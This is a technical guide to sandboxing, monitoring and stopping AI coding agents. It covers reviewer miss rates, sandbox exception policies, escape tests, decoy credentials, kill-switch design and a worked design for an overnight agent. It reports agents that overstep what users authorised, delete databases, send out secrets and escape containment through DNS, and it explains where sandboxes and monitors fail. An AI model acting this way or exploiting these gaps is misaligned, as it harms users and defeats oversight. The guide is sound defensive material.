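In Anthropic's first published tests, the reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. That is about nine misses in only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 40 of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

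In the newer study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. Requiring approval from both would have let 110 through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone, so adding a person would have made almost no difference. But these commands were obviously dangerous, and a developer may have information that auto mode lacks, such as that a folder named "old" holds the only copy of the accounts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

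Auto mode also did better in real sessions, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain part of the gap.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex made a larger difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

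### A reviewer that can run commands outside the sandbox

When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the agent can ask to run it again without the sandbox. The user's settings determine who decides:

| Setting | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user decides |
| Auto mode | The reviewing model decides |
| "Don't ask" mode | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass mode | The command runs without a check |
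| Strict sandbox, in any mode | Claude Code ignores the request |

Anyone or anything that can approve an exception is part of the sandbox's boundary. If a reviewer can lift the sandbox's limits, the worst permitted action becomes the worst action that the reviewer might approve and the user's account can perform.

Suppose the agent makes three dangerous requests in a row, and the reviewer has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one request gets through before the user takes over is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. A reviewer that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one, so the real figure may be much lower, though it won't be zero.

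Bypass mode has no reviewer, so a user who turns on the sandbox and then chooses this mode makes the sandbox optional for the agent, unless another setting blocks retries outside it. A saved rule can do the same for a single program. If the user always allows `curl`, which transfers data over the network, that rule also lets `curl` run outside the sandbox, where the list of approved destinations doesn't apply.

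Anthropic describes automatic review as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox. A sensible arrangement lets the reviewer judge actions within a fixed outer limit that it can't lift, so that the limit contains the reviewer's mistakes.

Auto mode now also has "hard denies", actions the reviewer should refuse even if the user asks for them. They include sending secrets to an outside address, which the agent did in Anthropic's phishing exercise when an innocent employee told it to. Unlike a network block, a hard deny works only if the reviewer recognises the action, and in the earlier tests the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

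### How well the user can judge a command

Anthropic gives the example of an agent asking to run this command:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

An agent might need approval to run a command that deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. A developer can read the command and notice if it would delete something important, but an accountant using Claude Cowork could only guess. For this reason, Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary but lets Claude Code's users approve exceptions.

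In the study of testers, people who could read the commands still approved most of the dangerous ones, which weakens the case for relying on developers. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This kind of oversight becomes harder when several agents run at once.

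The form of the request may matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, an accountant can answer "Delete 212 files from Invoices?" much more easily than she can interpret a command. The harness should count the files itself, because the agent's description could be wrong.

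### Rules set by an administrator

An administrator can decide on exceptions once for a whole company, with more time to think than a user in the middle of a task. In Claude Code, the administrator can turn the sandbox on for everyone, stop the program from starting without it and disable requests to leave it.

In GitHub Copilot, a company's settings similarly override users' own, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). Copilot fetches the company's settings whenever a user signs in and refreshes them every hour. Administrators can also stop users from turning off permission requests in Copilot's command-line tool and in the editor VS Code, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

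A company policy can be looser than it appears because of how products combine it with developers' own settings. In Claude Code, the administrator's value overrides the developer's for on-off settings. For lists, developers can add their own entries unless the administrator locks the list, which is possible for readable folders and network destinations. The lists of writable folders and of commands that run outside the sandbox have no such lock, so a developer can exempt Docker even where the company requires the sandbox.

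Copilot lets a company give different teams different settings. According to GitHub (2026), if a developer belongs to several teams, Copilot uses the least restrictive team value for each setting, within any limits the company has locked. Joining a second team can therefore loosen a developer's restrictions without anyone changing a policy.

The policy also has to cover every program through which people use the agent. When GitHub (2026) extended its managed settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent in July, it warned that any program outside the policy is a gap.

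An administrator can also allow no exceptions. This suits unattended work, where nobody is available to answer a request. The agent can still do its job if the sandbox already permits everything the job needs. For example, the shop's agent could run in a microVM with its own Docker Engine, where it could start the test database without an exception.

### Rules for a safe exception

An exception should give the agent only the extra access it needs. If a tool needs one more folder or website, the developer should add that folder or website and keep the tool in the sandbox. A rule that lets every Docker command run outside the sandbox lets the agent do anything Docker can do on the host. Even a rule for `docker compose` is broad, because that command follows a project file that the agent may be able to edit after the developer approves the rule. The developer should approve the exact command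 and keep the file where the agent can't change it.

An exception should end with the task that needed it. In Claude Code's auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent lists the network addresses that each command needs, and approval lasts only while that command runs. If a user in manual mode chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for an address, Claude Code saves the permission for later sessions. Where the company requires the sandbox, the saved permission applies to all of that user's projects, so a stricter company setting can broaden an individual exception.

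Each exception should be recorded so that someone can find out later what happened. A useful record includes the exact command, the extra access granted, who or what approved it and when the permission expires. If the same exception appears every day, the team can replace it with a narrow permanent rule.

The record can also include the agent's reason for requesting access. Zed shows users this reason along with the access the agent wants, while Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewing model. The reason may help a person understand an unusual request, but a mistaken or hijacked agent can give a convincing one, so the decision should depend mainly on what the access would allow.

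The program that decides whether to grant an exception must be outside the sandbox, along with its records, or the agent could approve its own requests. That program should also apply the permission only to what the user approved, as Zed's sandbox does when a folder's real location changes after approval.

No exception should let the agent change the policy, because the agent could then make a temporary permission permanent. Claude Code's sandbox protects the program's settings files for this reason. Anthropic warns that if a user turns off file isolation, a command can edit those files and give itself more access the next time it runs.

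A project's settings shouldn't be able to loosen the policy either. Before version 2.1.285, they could re-enable requests to leave the sandbox after the user had disabled them. Like the flaws that let project settings take effect before the user trusted the project, this let a stranger's file override the user's restrictions.

### When the policy isn't in force

Rules for exceptions have no effect if the sandbox isn't running. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and even after a user turns it on, commands run without it if a required component is missing. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, a warning appears in this case, but nobody may see it during unattended work. Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows.

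Zed's sandbox has been on by default since version 1.14, but on Windows it works only through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. GitHub says that a command shell in the Copilot app fails with an error if the computer can't enforce the requested limits. Users report in a Cursor forum thread, *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, that Cursor sometimes goes back to asking for approval. That is safer than running everything unchecked, but it brings back approval fatigue.

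A sandbox that fails closed blocks commands when it can't enforce its limits. Claude Code has a setting for this that makes it exit at startup if the sandbox can't run. The setting also stops Claude Code from working directly on Windows, so a company would have to move those users to WSL or a container. For unattended agents, the delay is usually worth it, because an agent that doesn't start can't damage anything.

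A policy can also fail to take effect without anyone noticing. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* explains that malformed settings files and unsupported settings can cause this. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for Copilot's company settings that can find such errors, but a valid file may still not have loaded, so a company also has to test that the restrictions work.

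Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default also applies to typing errors. If Claude Code can't interpret a numerical address in its list of blocked destinations, that entry blocks nothing. If the address is in the list of allowed destinations, Claude Code may drop the entry, and the user notices when a connection fails.

A correct change may also take effect too late. In the Copilot app, new limits on files, networks and credentials apply only to sessions that start or restart afterwards. An administrator who withdraws a dangerous permission therefore has to restart any running sessions, or the agents in them will keep it.

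## Testing the sandbox, detecting failures and stopping the agent

Checking that a sandbox's limits are in force requires trying to break them from inside. The web shop can do most of this with a short script that attempts forbidden actions using harmless markers, such as a file containing only a random string. Unlike a model, which may decline to try, the script makes the same attempts on every run, so a blocked attempt is evidence about the sandbox rather than the model.

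### A test procedure

The shop's developer plants a marker file in her home folder and sets up a small web server that isn't on the allowlist. The server should be her own, so that a failed test doesn't bother anyone else. She then runs the script inside the sandbox:

| Attempt from inside | Expected result | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Read the marker file | Error | The random string appears nowhere in the sandbox's output or the prompts sent to the model |
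| Create a file in the home folder and another among the project's Git hooks | Error | Neither file exists on the host |
| Contact the forbidden server, by name and by numerical address | No connection | Neither the server nor its domain's DNS server has a record of the attempt |
| Take 250 MB of memory after she has lowered the limit to 200 MB | The kernel refuses or ends the program | The host measured no more than 200 MB |

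The outside check is necessary because results inside the sandbox can suggest a breach that didn't happen or miss one that did. With an overlay, the script may appear to change a protected file when it has changed only the temporary layer. In older versions of Docker Sandboxes, a web connection could fail after the name lookup had already left the sandbox.

The script should also try permitted actions, such as reading a file in the workspace and contacting an approved address. If the approved address can't be reached either, the forbidden connection may have failed only because the network was down. The developer should repeat the file checks through each of the agent's tools, since a built-in file reader or a local MCP server may not follow the rules for shell commands.

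The shop should rerun the test after every change, including software updates, new allowlist entries and new company policies. For unattended work, a program on the host can run the test before each launch and start the agent only if every check passes.

### Four sandboxes against six kinds of attack

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, describes a test in which TNG told agents running models such as Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet to escape their sandboxes, and gave them a list of targets. TNG built a project around a fake app, with a file of API keys and some user data, and put a folder of fake secrets outside the project. The agents ran in bypass mode so that TNG could test only what the sandboxes enforced.

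The six kinds of attack were reading the project's key file, reading outside the project, writing or deleting outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out and running dangerous commands.

| Sandbox | Key file in the project | Files outside the project | Internet access and sending data out | Dangerous commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox, on macOS | Readable | Readable, but protected from changes | Open, and the agent uploaded the whole key file | Strong against attempts to gain more privileges |
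| Nono | Readable on Linux | No separate result | Restricted only with careful configuration | No separate result |
| OMAC, built by TNG | Blocked | Blocked | Through a proxy | Subject to interactive approval |
| Docker-based container, built by TNG | Blocked | Blocked | Locked down | The agent wiped the container's files, but the host was unharmed |

No sandbox blocked everything. The explanations for the failures are more useful than the ranking, which is weak evidence about which product to buy because TNG's own two products did best and TNG doesn't give the number of attempts.

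On Linux, Nono relies on Landlock, which has no simple way to exclude one file inside a permitted folder. The developer can avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the project.

Claude Code's sandbox normally blocks unapproved destinations, so its open network is surprising. Bypass mode, which removes the check on requests for extra access, may be the reason. If so, the result applies only to sandbox users who also choose that mode.

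TNG lists the wiped container as a failure, but a designer who had put only a copy of the project in it would have lost very little.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the shop runs 300 random trials and the sandbox blocks every forbidden action. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

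*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so an upper bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. An upper bound of 1% is not very reassuring for a company that runs 500 sessions a day, because it allows for five failures a day.

The trials must also vary in the ways real sessions do. Running one script 300 times on the same machine mostly tests a single configuration. Claude Code once failed to protect a settings file if the file was missing at startup. Trials on projects that already had the file would all have passed, however many were run.

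The 1% bound applies to ordinary accidents that resemble the trials, but it is little help in estimating whether an adversary that deliberately searches for a gap will find one. Suppose a gap appears in only one of 10,000 possible configurations. A set of 300 random trials has about a 3% chance of including it, but an agent that looks for the gap and can create that configuration may need only one attempt.

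Operators can test against this kind of adversary by having a skilled person or another agent search for flaws. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could let an attacker run code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. A script that checks known limits would have been very unlikely to find this flaw.

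If a thorough search for weaknesses finds nothing, that is evidence only that attackers no more capable than the searcher would also find nothing, so the operator has to repeat the search when a stronger model becomes available. OpenAI is investing in automated tests that continuously attack its boundaries.

### Records the agent can't change

Some failures will get past the tests, so the operator needs records to detect and reconstruct them. A useful set covers:

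- commands, with their start and end times
- files that the agent created, changed or deleted
- network connections and name lookups, including refused ones
- uses of each credential, with the run responsible
- exceptions and changes to the policy
- the prompts sent to the model and its replies
- the version and settings of the sandbox

Programs outside the sandbox should write these records and store them where the agent has no access. Otherwise an agent that deletes the wrong files may delete the evidence too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a company that lets an agent install software updates and grants it write access across the file system. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does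 both because its permissions allow it.

Keeping logs outside the sandbox also helps the operator notice contradictions. If the harness recorded one download while the proxy recorded 400 connections, something the agent started was making connections that the harness didn't record. The guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against the system's logs.

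According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training its most advanced models require tamper-proof records of what agents do in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use.

The monitoring software needs testing too. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

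Complete records can be very large and may contain passwords and customers' details, so the operator should restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. Like snapshots, the records have to last until somebody notices the damage.

### Decoy credentials

A log may record a theft as an ordinary, authorised request. A decoy credential can make some thefts easier to notice. It looks like a working key but gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. Anthropic used a related idea when it added a marker to the Slack thread that contained its phishing prompt.

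The shop could set one up as follows:

1. Create a cloud account with no permissions and no way to spend money.
2. Put its key in a file that the agent has no reason to open. A decoy outside the permitted folders tests the file boundary, while one inside the workspace can reveal an agent that is looking for spare credentials.
3. Use a different decoy for each sandbox, so that an alert identifies the source.
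4. Ask the cloud provider to send an alert whenever anyone tries the key.
5. Have the proxy look for the key in outgoing traffic as well, because a blocked request never reaches the provider.

The proxy can do this only if it decrypts the traffic, and it may miss a key that the agent has altered. The provider's alert still works in that case because a thief has to restore the key before using it.

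Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, so false alarms should be rare, though a security scanner that tries every key it finds could still cause one. A decoy also misses a lot, because an agent that steals only customer records never touches it and a capable agent may recognise it as a trap. It supplements the other records but can't show that nothing has leaked.

### When security software can't see into a virtual machine

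A virtual machine such as Claude Cowork's hides the agent's programs from security software on the host. According to Anthropic, that software detects only a single hypervisor process. If administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs once an hour, an attack can run for almost an hour before any of its log entries reach them.

A company can install a second copy of the security software in the virtual machine, but an agent with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. It is safer to monitor the places where the agent's actions leave the machine: the network proxy, the shared folder and the service that supplies credentials. The agent doesn't control these, and most actions that could harm anything outside the machine pass through them. Their records won't show which program inside the machine was responsible, so an investigator will also want the internal logs, although the agent could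 have altered them.

### A quick alert and a slow stop at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an agent at OpenAI used name lookups to reach a public chatbot. The company's monitoring detected the escape within minutes, but the agent kept running for hours.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, and another two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

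The first warning signs came weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Detection was much faster in September, but this saved little time because nobody acted on the alert promptly and the automatic shutdown didn't work.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the training run, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Only the second assumption was right, and the incident showed that a third was needed, that someone or something would stop the run after an alert. In its report on the July intrusion, OpenAI had already concluded that prevention, detection and mitigation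 must be independent of one another.

The incident exposed two faults that needed separate repairs, because closing the gap in name lookups would not have made the shutdown work. Within a week, OpenAI had paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would lift the pause only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break the system. BNN Bloomberg reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI's agents had tested the environments and the company had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run in its place.

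The later evidence on the shutdown is OpenAI's statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes an automatic stop. According to 日本時事新聞, this stop ends the model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

### How much can leave before the stop

The largest amount of data that an agent can send out before someone stops it is

possible loss = transfer rate × time to stop

An agent that finds a route carrying 10 MB per second could send out 90 GB in two and a half hours. In the September incident, the agent used name lookups, which carry far less, and sent only clues about a person. The same delay with an ordinary web connection could have done serious harm.

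| Delay | Length | Possible loss at 10 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| From acknowledgement to the manual stop in September | 2.5 hours | 90 GB |
| The longest check that OpenAI's pause rule allows | 30 minutes | 18 GB |
| From the start of the escape to the alert in September | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 9 GB |
| From a stop order to the end of the model's output | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 350 MB |

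In September, these delays added up to as much as 2 hours and 48 minutes between the first connection and the stop. At 10 MB per second, about 101 GB could be lost in that time.

An owner can also use the formula to work out how quickly the agent must be stopped. If the shop could tolerate losing 1 GB, it would have 100 seconds at this rate to detect the problem and stop the agent. A person can't reliably respond that quickly, so the shop needs an automatic stop or a slower connection. Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes per second would reduce the loss over two and a half hours from 90 GB to 900 MB.

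But neither would protect the shop's customer database, which is only 200 MB and could be copied out in 20 seconds at the faster rate. A fast stop, like a cap on volume, does little to protect small secrets, though it also interrupts long series of harmful actions.

### OpenAI's pause rule

In August 2026, OpenAI described a rule for deciding when to pause a run. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

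If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule stops the agent when there is doubt, much as default deny blocks access that hasn't been explicitly allowed. A pause usually does less harm than an escape, especially if the run can resume from a saved state. The two half-hours can still add up to an hour, and in that time an agent could send out 36 GB at 10 MB per second. If the rule applied to the September alert, the pause came about two hours late.

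OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. In August the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of the more capable Astra with tools. Before the Hugging Face incident, it had not covered all runs that used tools.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the DNS incident, sets out early guidelines for future runs. One is an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have ended the September run, because a person acknowledged the alert after three minutes. The automatic stop described in November is stronger because detection itself triggers it. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every related run as soon as someone finds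 a new flaw that undermines the safety case.

### A stop that doesn't depend on the agent

The stop control must be outside the sandbox and must work without the agent's cooperation. Summer Yue's messages from her phone didn't stop the agent that was deleting her email. Stopping the model's output isn't enough either, since a script that the agent has already started can continue to copy files. A complete procedure for the shop might be:

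1. Cut the sandbox's network access at the proxy and firewall.
2. Freeze the virtual machine, which stops every program in it and preserves its memory for investigators.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, because copies may exist elsewhere.
4. Stop any machines, scheduled jobs or other agents that it started.
5. Save the logs and a snapshot of the disk.
6. Fix the cause and repeat the sandbox tests before starting again.

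A program can carry out the first two steps within seconds. But if the stop depends on a command reaching the right machine, a broken connection or a crashed monitor can prevent it. The shop can instead have a monitor send the firewall an all-clear every 30 seconds, and have the firewall cut the sandbox's network access if none arrives for a minute. A crash then stops the agent instead of leaving it unsupervised. However, every fault in the monitor also interrupts legitimate work, so this suits agents whose worst permitted action is serious.

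### Practice drills

A drill tests the whole chain from the first harmful action to the stop. The shop could temporarily allow one server it owns and have a script in the sandbox send random data there, without warning the staff on duty. The server's log then gives the time of the first and last byte. For example:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Transfer begins to alert | 4 minutes |
| Alert to decision | 20 minutes |
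| Decision to last byte | 1 minute |

At 2 MB per second, 3 GB of data could be lost in these 25 minutes. Most of the delay comes from deciding whether to stop the agent, so giving the person on duty clear authority to stop it would help much more than buying faster detection software.

The drill should end only when the data stops. OpenAI's September response would have looked excellent if OpenAI had judged it by the acknowledgement. The shop should also run one drill at night, one with the usual expert away, and one with the automatic shutdown disabled. Afterwards, staff should remove the temporary permission and check that the server is unreachable again.

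### A checklist for an assessor

An outside assessor can use the guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate to check an operator's arrangements. The questions below follow its recommendations, and the second column suggests evidence to ask for:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can the agent write to its own logs? | A failed attempt from inside the sandbox |
| Does a person review every request to delete logs? | Examples of requests that the system held |
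| Do independent monitors check one another? | A test in which one is off and another raises the alert |
| Does unusual behaviour trigger an alert or a pause? | Times to alert and stop from the latest drill |
| Does the system check permissions at every request? | A permission that staff withdraw during a run, followed by a refusal |
| Can the operator return to a known good state? | A successful restoration |
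| Has the operator tested its incident response? | The date, the people involved and the problems they found |
| Does anyone regularly try to defeat the safeguards? | A list of findings, with the fixes and repeated tests |

The guidance also covers measures that depend on the model, such as clear instructions and filters for hostile text. An assessor should give these less weight than limits enforced outside the agent, because the agencies warn that agents may bypass instructions and may behave differently during an evaluation. An assessor can test the external limits with a script that tries to read a forbidden file, and the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

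The guidance sets no maximum time to stop an agent and no minimum number of tests, so two operators could both claim to follow it while one takes a minute and the other takes a day. The assessor must derive those figures from the owner's loss limit. The agencies also concede that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible with current evaluation methods, and they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. That is stricter than practice at companies such as Anthropic, whose agents can take down an internal service. An assessor who finds an agent with that much access should ask who accepted the risk and what stopping time the operator has demonstrated.

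## A complete design for a coding agent

This worked example uses an invented company and invented figures. The company sells booking software to dental clinics and holds the records of 60,000 patients. It wants an agent to fix bugs overnight in one of its 30 private code projects. For each bug, the agent reads the report, installs packages, changes the code, runs the tests and proposes the change for review. The reports quote emails from clinics, so text written by a stranger can reach the agent.

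### The agent under a developer's own account

A developer first runs the agent on her laptop under her own account, with permission requests off because she will be asleep. Her home folder contains a key to the company's cloud account, a GitHub token that can change all 30 projects, and an old export of patient records. Any change to the main version of the code goes live automatically.

She lists the worst permitted actions. "Money spent" includes repairs and legal claims as well as bills.

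| Worst permitted action | Data exposed | Work lost | Money spent | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload everything she can read | 60,000 patient records, 30 projects, saved passwords | None | £600,000 | 2 weeks to replace passwords, but the leak is permanent |
| Publish altered code to the live service | 60,000 patient records | 1 day of bookings | £500,000 | 1 week, but the leak is permanent |
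| Delete the live database and its backups | None | 1 month of bookings | £200,000 | 3 days |
| Attack another company's systems | That company's data | None | £100,000 | Months |
| Rent machines and call models all weekend | None | None | £16,380 | The money is gone |
| Erase the laptop | None | 2 days of her work | £1,000 | 1 day |

The weekend bill is based on 63 unsupervised hours, 20 rented machines at £3 an hour, and 500 model calls an hour at £0.40 each. The deletion can happen without an attacker. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the one at PocketOS began when the agent ran into mismatched credentials.

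The company decides that no action the agent can complete without a person may cost more than £5,000 or stop the service for more than a day. Only the last row meets both limits.

### Computing power

The developer moves the agent into a microVM. Anthropic considers Claude Code's built-in sandbox not enough on its own for fully unattended work, because it restricts only shell commands. For now, the agent can still read her home folder from inside the microVM.

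The settings in this example use an invented format:

```
machine:         a new microVM for each fault
processors:      4
memory:          8 GB
processes:       500
disk:            30 GB, including logs
time:            3 hours
model calls:     £12 per fault, £60 per day in total
```

The weekend's model bill falls from £12,600 to £240, since the 63 hours fall on four calendar days. The agent could still use the cloud key to spend £3,780 on rented machines. The limits also hinder some legitimate work, since a few faults will take longer than three hours to fix and tests that open several browsers may run out of memory.

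### Files

```
workspace:       a fresh copy of one project, latest version only
home folder:     not shared
clipboard:       not shared
skills folder:   not shared
at the end:      copy the changes out, then destroy the microVM
```

The agent no longer has the cloud key, the patient export or access to the laptop's files. It therefore can't delete the database, rent machines or erase the laptop. It still needs the model key and a way to propose changes, so the developer temporarily puts that key and her GitHub token in the microVM.

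She leaves out the project's history because it may contain a password that somebody deleted last year. This makes some faults harder to fix, since the agent can't look up when they first appeared. Tests that need a settings file get one with fake values.

The clipboard and shared skills folder are easy to forget. Docker warns that programs in its local sandboxes can write text to the host's clipboard, and a user might then paste that text into a terminal. Its sandboxes can also share a folder of skills (reusable instructions and scripts for agents). The folder is read-only by default, but any sandbox with write access can change the skills that all the others load.

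Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* suggests working without any shared host folder as agents take on more of the work. Removing such a sandbox deletes its files, so the program that destroys the microVM must first check that it has copied the changes out.

### Network

```
default:           block, including name lookups and private addresses
model service:     allow, through a gateway on the host
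GitHub:            allow for now
web search:        off
blocked requests:  list each address and command in the proposal
```

The agent can no longer attack strangers' systems or upload files to an arbitrary website, but it could still send the code to a stranger's GitHub account.

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a comparable sandbox for one developer's laptop, built from about 1,500 lines of scripts and settings plus a proxy for model calls. The host's kernel drops the agent's traffic to private addresses, so the rule holds whatever the agent does inside the sandbox. But the allowlist includes GitHub and Hugging Face, and the network proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so the same kind of leak is possible.

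The last setting copies a feature of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. When the agent's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed change so the reviewer can see what the agent tried to reach. GitHub's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, whereas the microVM's rules cover every program inside it.

The agent can no longer read documentation online or test against the real payment service, so the company gives it saved documentation and a fake payment service that returns typical replies.

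### Packages

The network rules have also stopped the agent from installing anything. The developer doesn't want to reopen the public package sites or run a shared package service, which was how agents at OpenAI reached the internet. She attaches a disk instead:

```
packages:          approved versions, on a read-only disk
updates:           every night, by a separate download program
new releases:      wait 7 days, except urgent security fixes
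missing package:   stop and name it in the morning report
```

The agent can't use the disk to send private code out or leave a file for another sandbox. A malicious package could still run in the microVM, but the seven-day wait gives other people time to discover it first.

If one fault in ten needs a package that isn't on the disk, the company gets those fixes at least a day late. A company that can't maintain such a disk could install packages before the agent starts. Docker says that with its proxy, credentials meant only for installation stop working before the agent launches. The agent still has to stop if it needs another package after that.

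### Credentials

The GitHub token is now the most dangerous thing in the microVM, since the agent could use it to publish altered code to the live service. The developer removes it, along with the model key:

```
inside the microVM:   no real credentials, no SSH agent
model gateway:        replace any key with the company's own
                      allow text generation, refuse file storage
GitHub:               block
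publishing program:   runs on the host
                      may create one branch per fault
                      may open a draft proposal in one project
                      may not approve, merge or change settings
                      rejects changes to editor, agent and deployment settings
```

The agent writes its changes to a folder, and the publishing program turns them into a proposal. The agent itself can no longer alter the main version, touch the other 29 projects or upload code to GitHub. To check the gateway, the developer puts a second company key in the sandbox and confirms that a request made with it still goes to the usual account.

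GitHub builds similar limits into its cloud agent, which can push to only one branch and open only draft proposals. The person who requested a change can't approve it. By default, automated jobs don't run until someone with write access has reviewed the code. The company copies this rule too, because those jobs may have their own credentials.

Under these rules, the agent can't fix a fault in the deployment settings, so a person has to. It also can't read old proposals that might explain the code.

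### Exceptions

```
sandbox can't start:         don't run the agent
request to leave sandbox:    refuse
request for extra access:    record it for the morning
approved access:             lasts for one fault
policy file:                 stored where the agent can't write
policy changes:              a second developer approves
```

These settings prevent an exception from restoring a row already removed from the table, but they don't remove any more rows. They also cause delays, because a run that needs more access at 2 a.m. has to wait until morning.

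*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a looser arrangement for OpenAI's own developers, in which a second model can approve low-risk requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Some harmless commands, such as listing proposals on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. This saves time for a developer at her desk, but the company's overnight agent has a narrower job and runs unattended.

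NVIDIA argues against saving any approvals, since an attacker could later exploit one that a user gave for a good reason. The company follows this advice for single requests. If fixing several faults requires the same package, it adds the package to the disk instead of saving an approval.

When the developer works with Claude Code in the daytime, she can get some of the same protection from its built-in sandbox. Anthropic documents the settings:

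```
sandbox.enabled = true
sandbox.failIfUnavailable = true
sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands = false
sandbox.network.strictAllowlist = true
```

The second makes the sandbox fail closed, and the fourth blocks unlisted sites without asking. She also has to list the credential files to hide.

### Stopping the agent

```
stop when:      the run reaches 3 hours or £12
                a decoy key appears in its traffic
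                it tries 20 blocked addresses
                the monitor is silent for 60 seconds
to stop:        cut the network
                freeze the microVM
                cancel its access to the gateway
then:           alert the developer on duty
restart:        only by a person
logs:           keep for 90 days, outside the microVM
```

The stop procedure limits the damage if an earlier setting fails. It is probably too slow to keep a small project from leaking, but it could interrupt an attack on another company, which usually takes many steps.

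An ordinary installer that keeps retrying a blocked address could also trigger the stop. The company should check the first week's logs before deciding whether 20 is the right number. OpenAI similarly uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or interrupts work and where the settings need adjusting.

### What the finished design still permits

| Worst remaining outcome | Data exposed | Work lost | Money spent | Recovery time | Who must catch it |
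|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve a harmful change | 60,000 patient records | 1 day of bookings | £500,000 | 1 week, but the leak is permanent | The reviewers |
| A reviewer runs planted code outside a sandbox | Everything that reviewer can read | 1 month of bookings | £600,000 or more | 2 weeks, but the leak is permanent | The reviewer, before running it |
| The model provider receives private code | 1 project | None | None, unless the provider leaks it | Permanent | The manager who approves the provider |
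| The agent wastes its whole weekend allowance | None | None | £240 | The money is gone | Whoever reads Monday's report |
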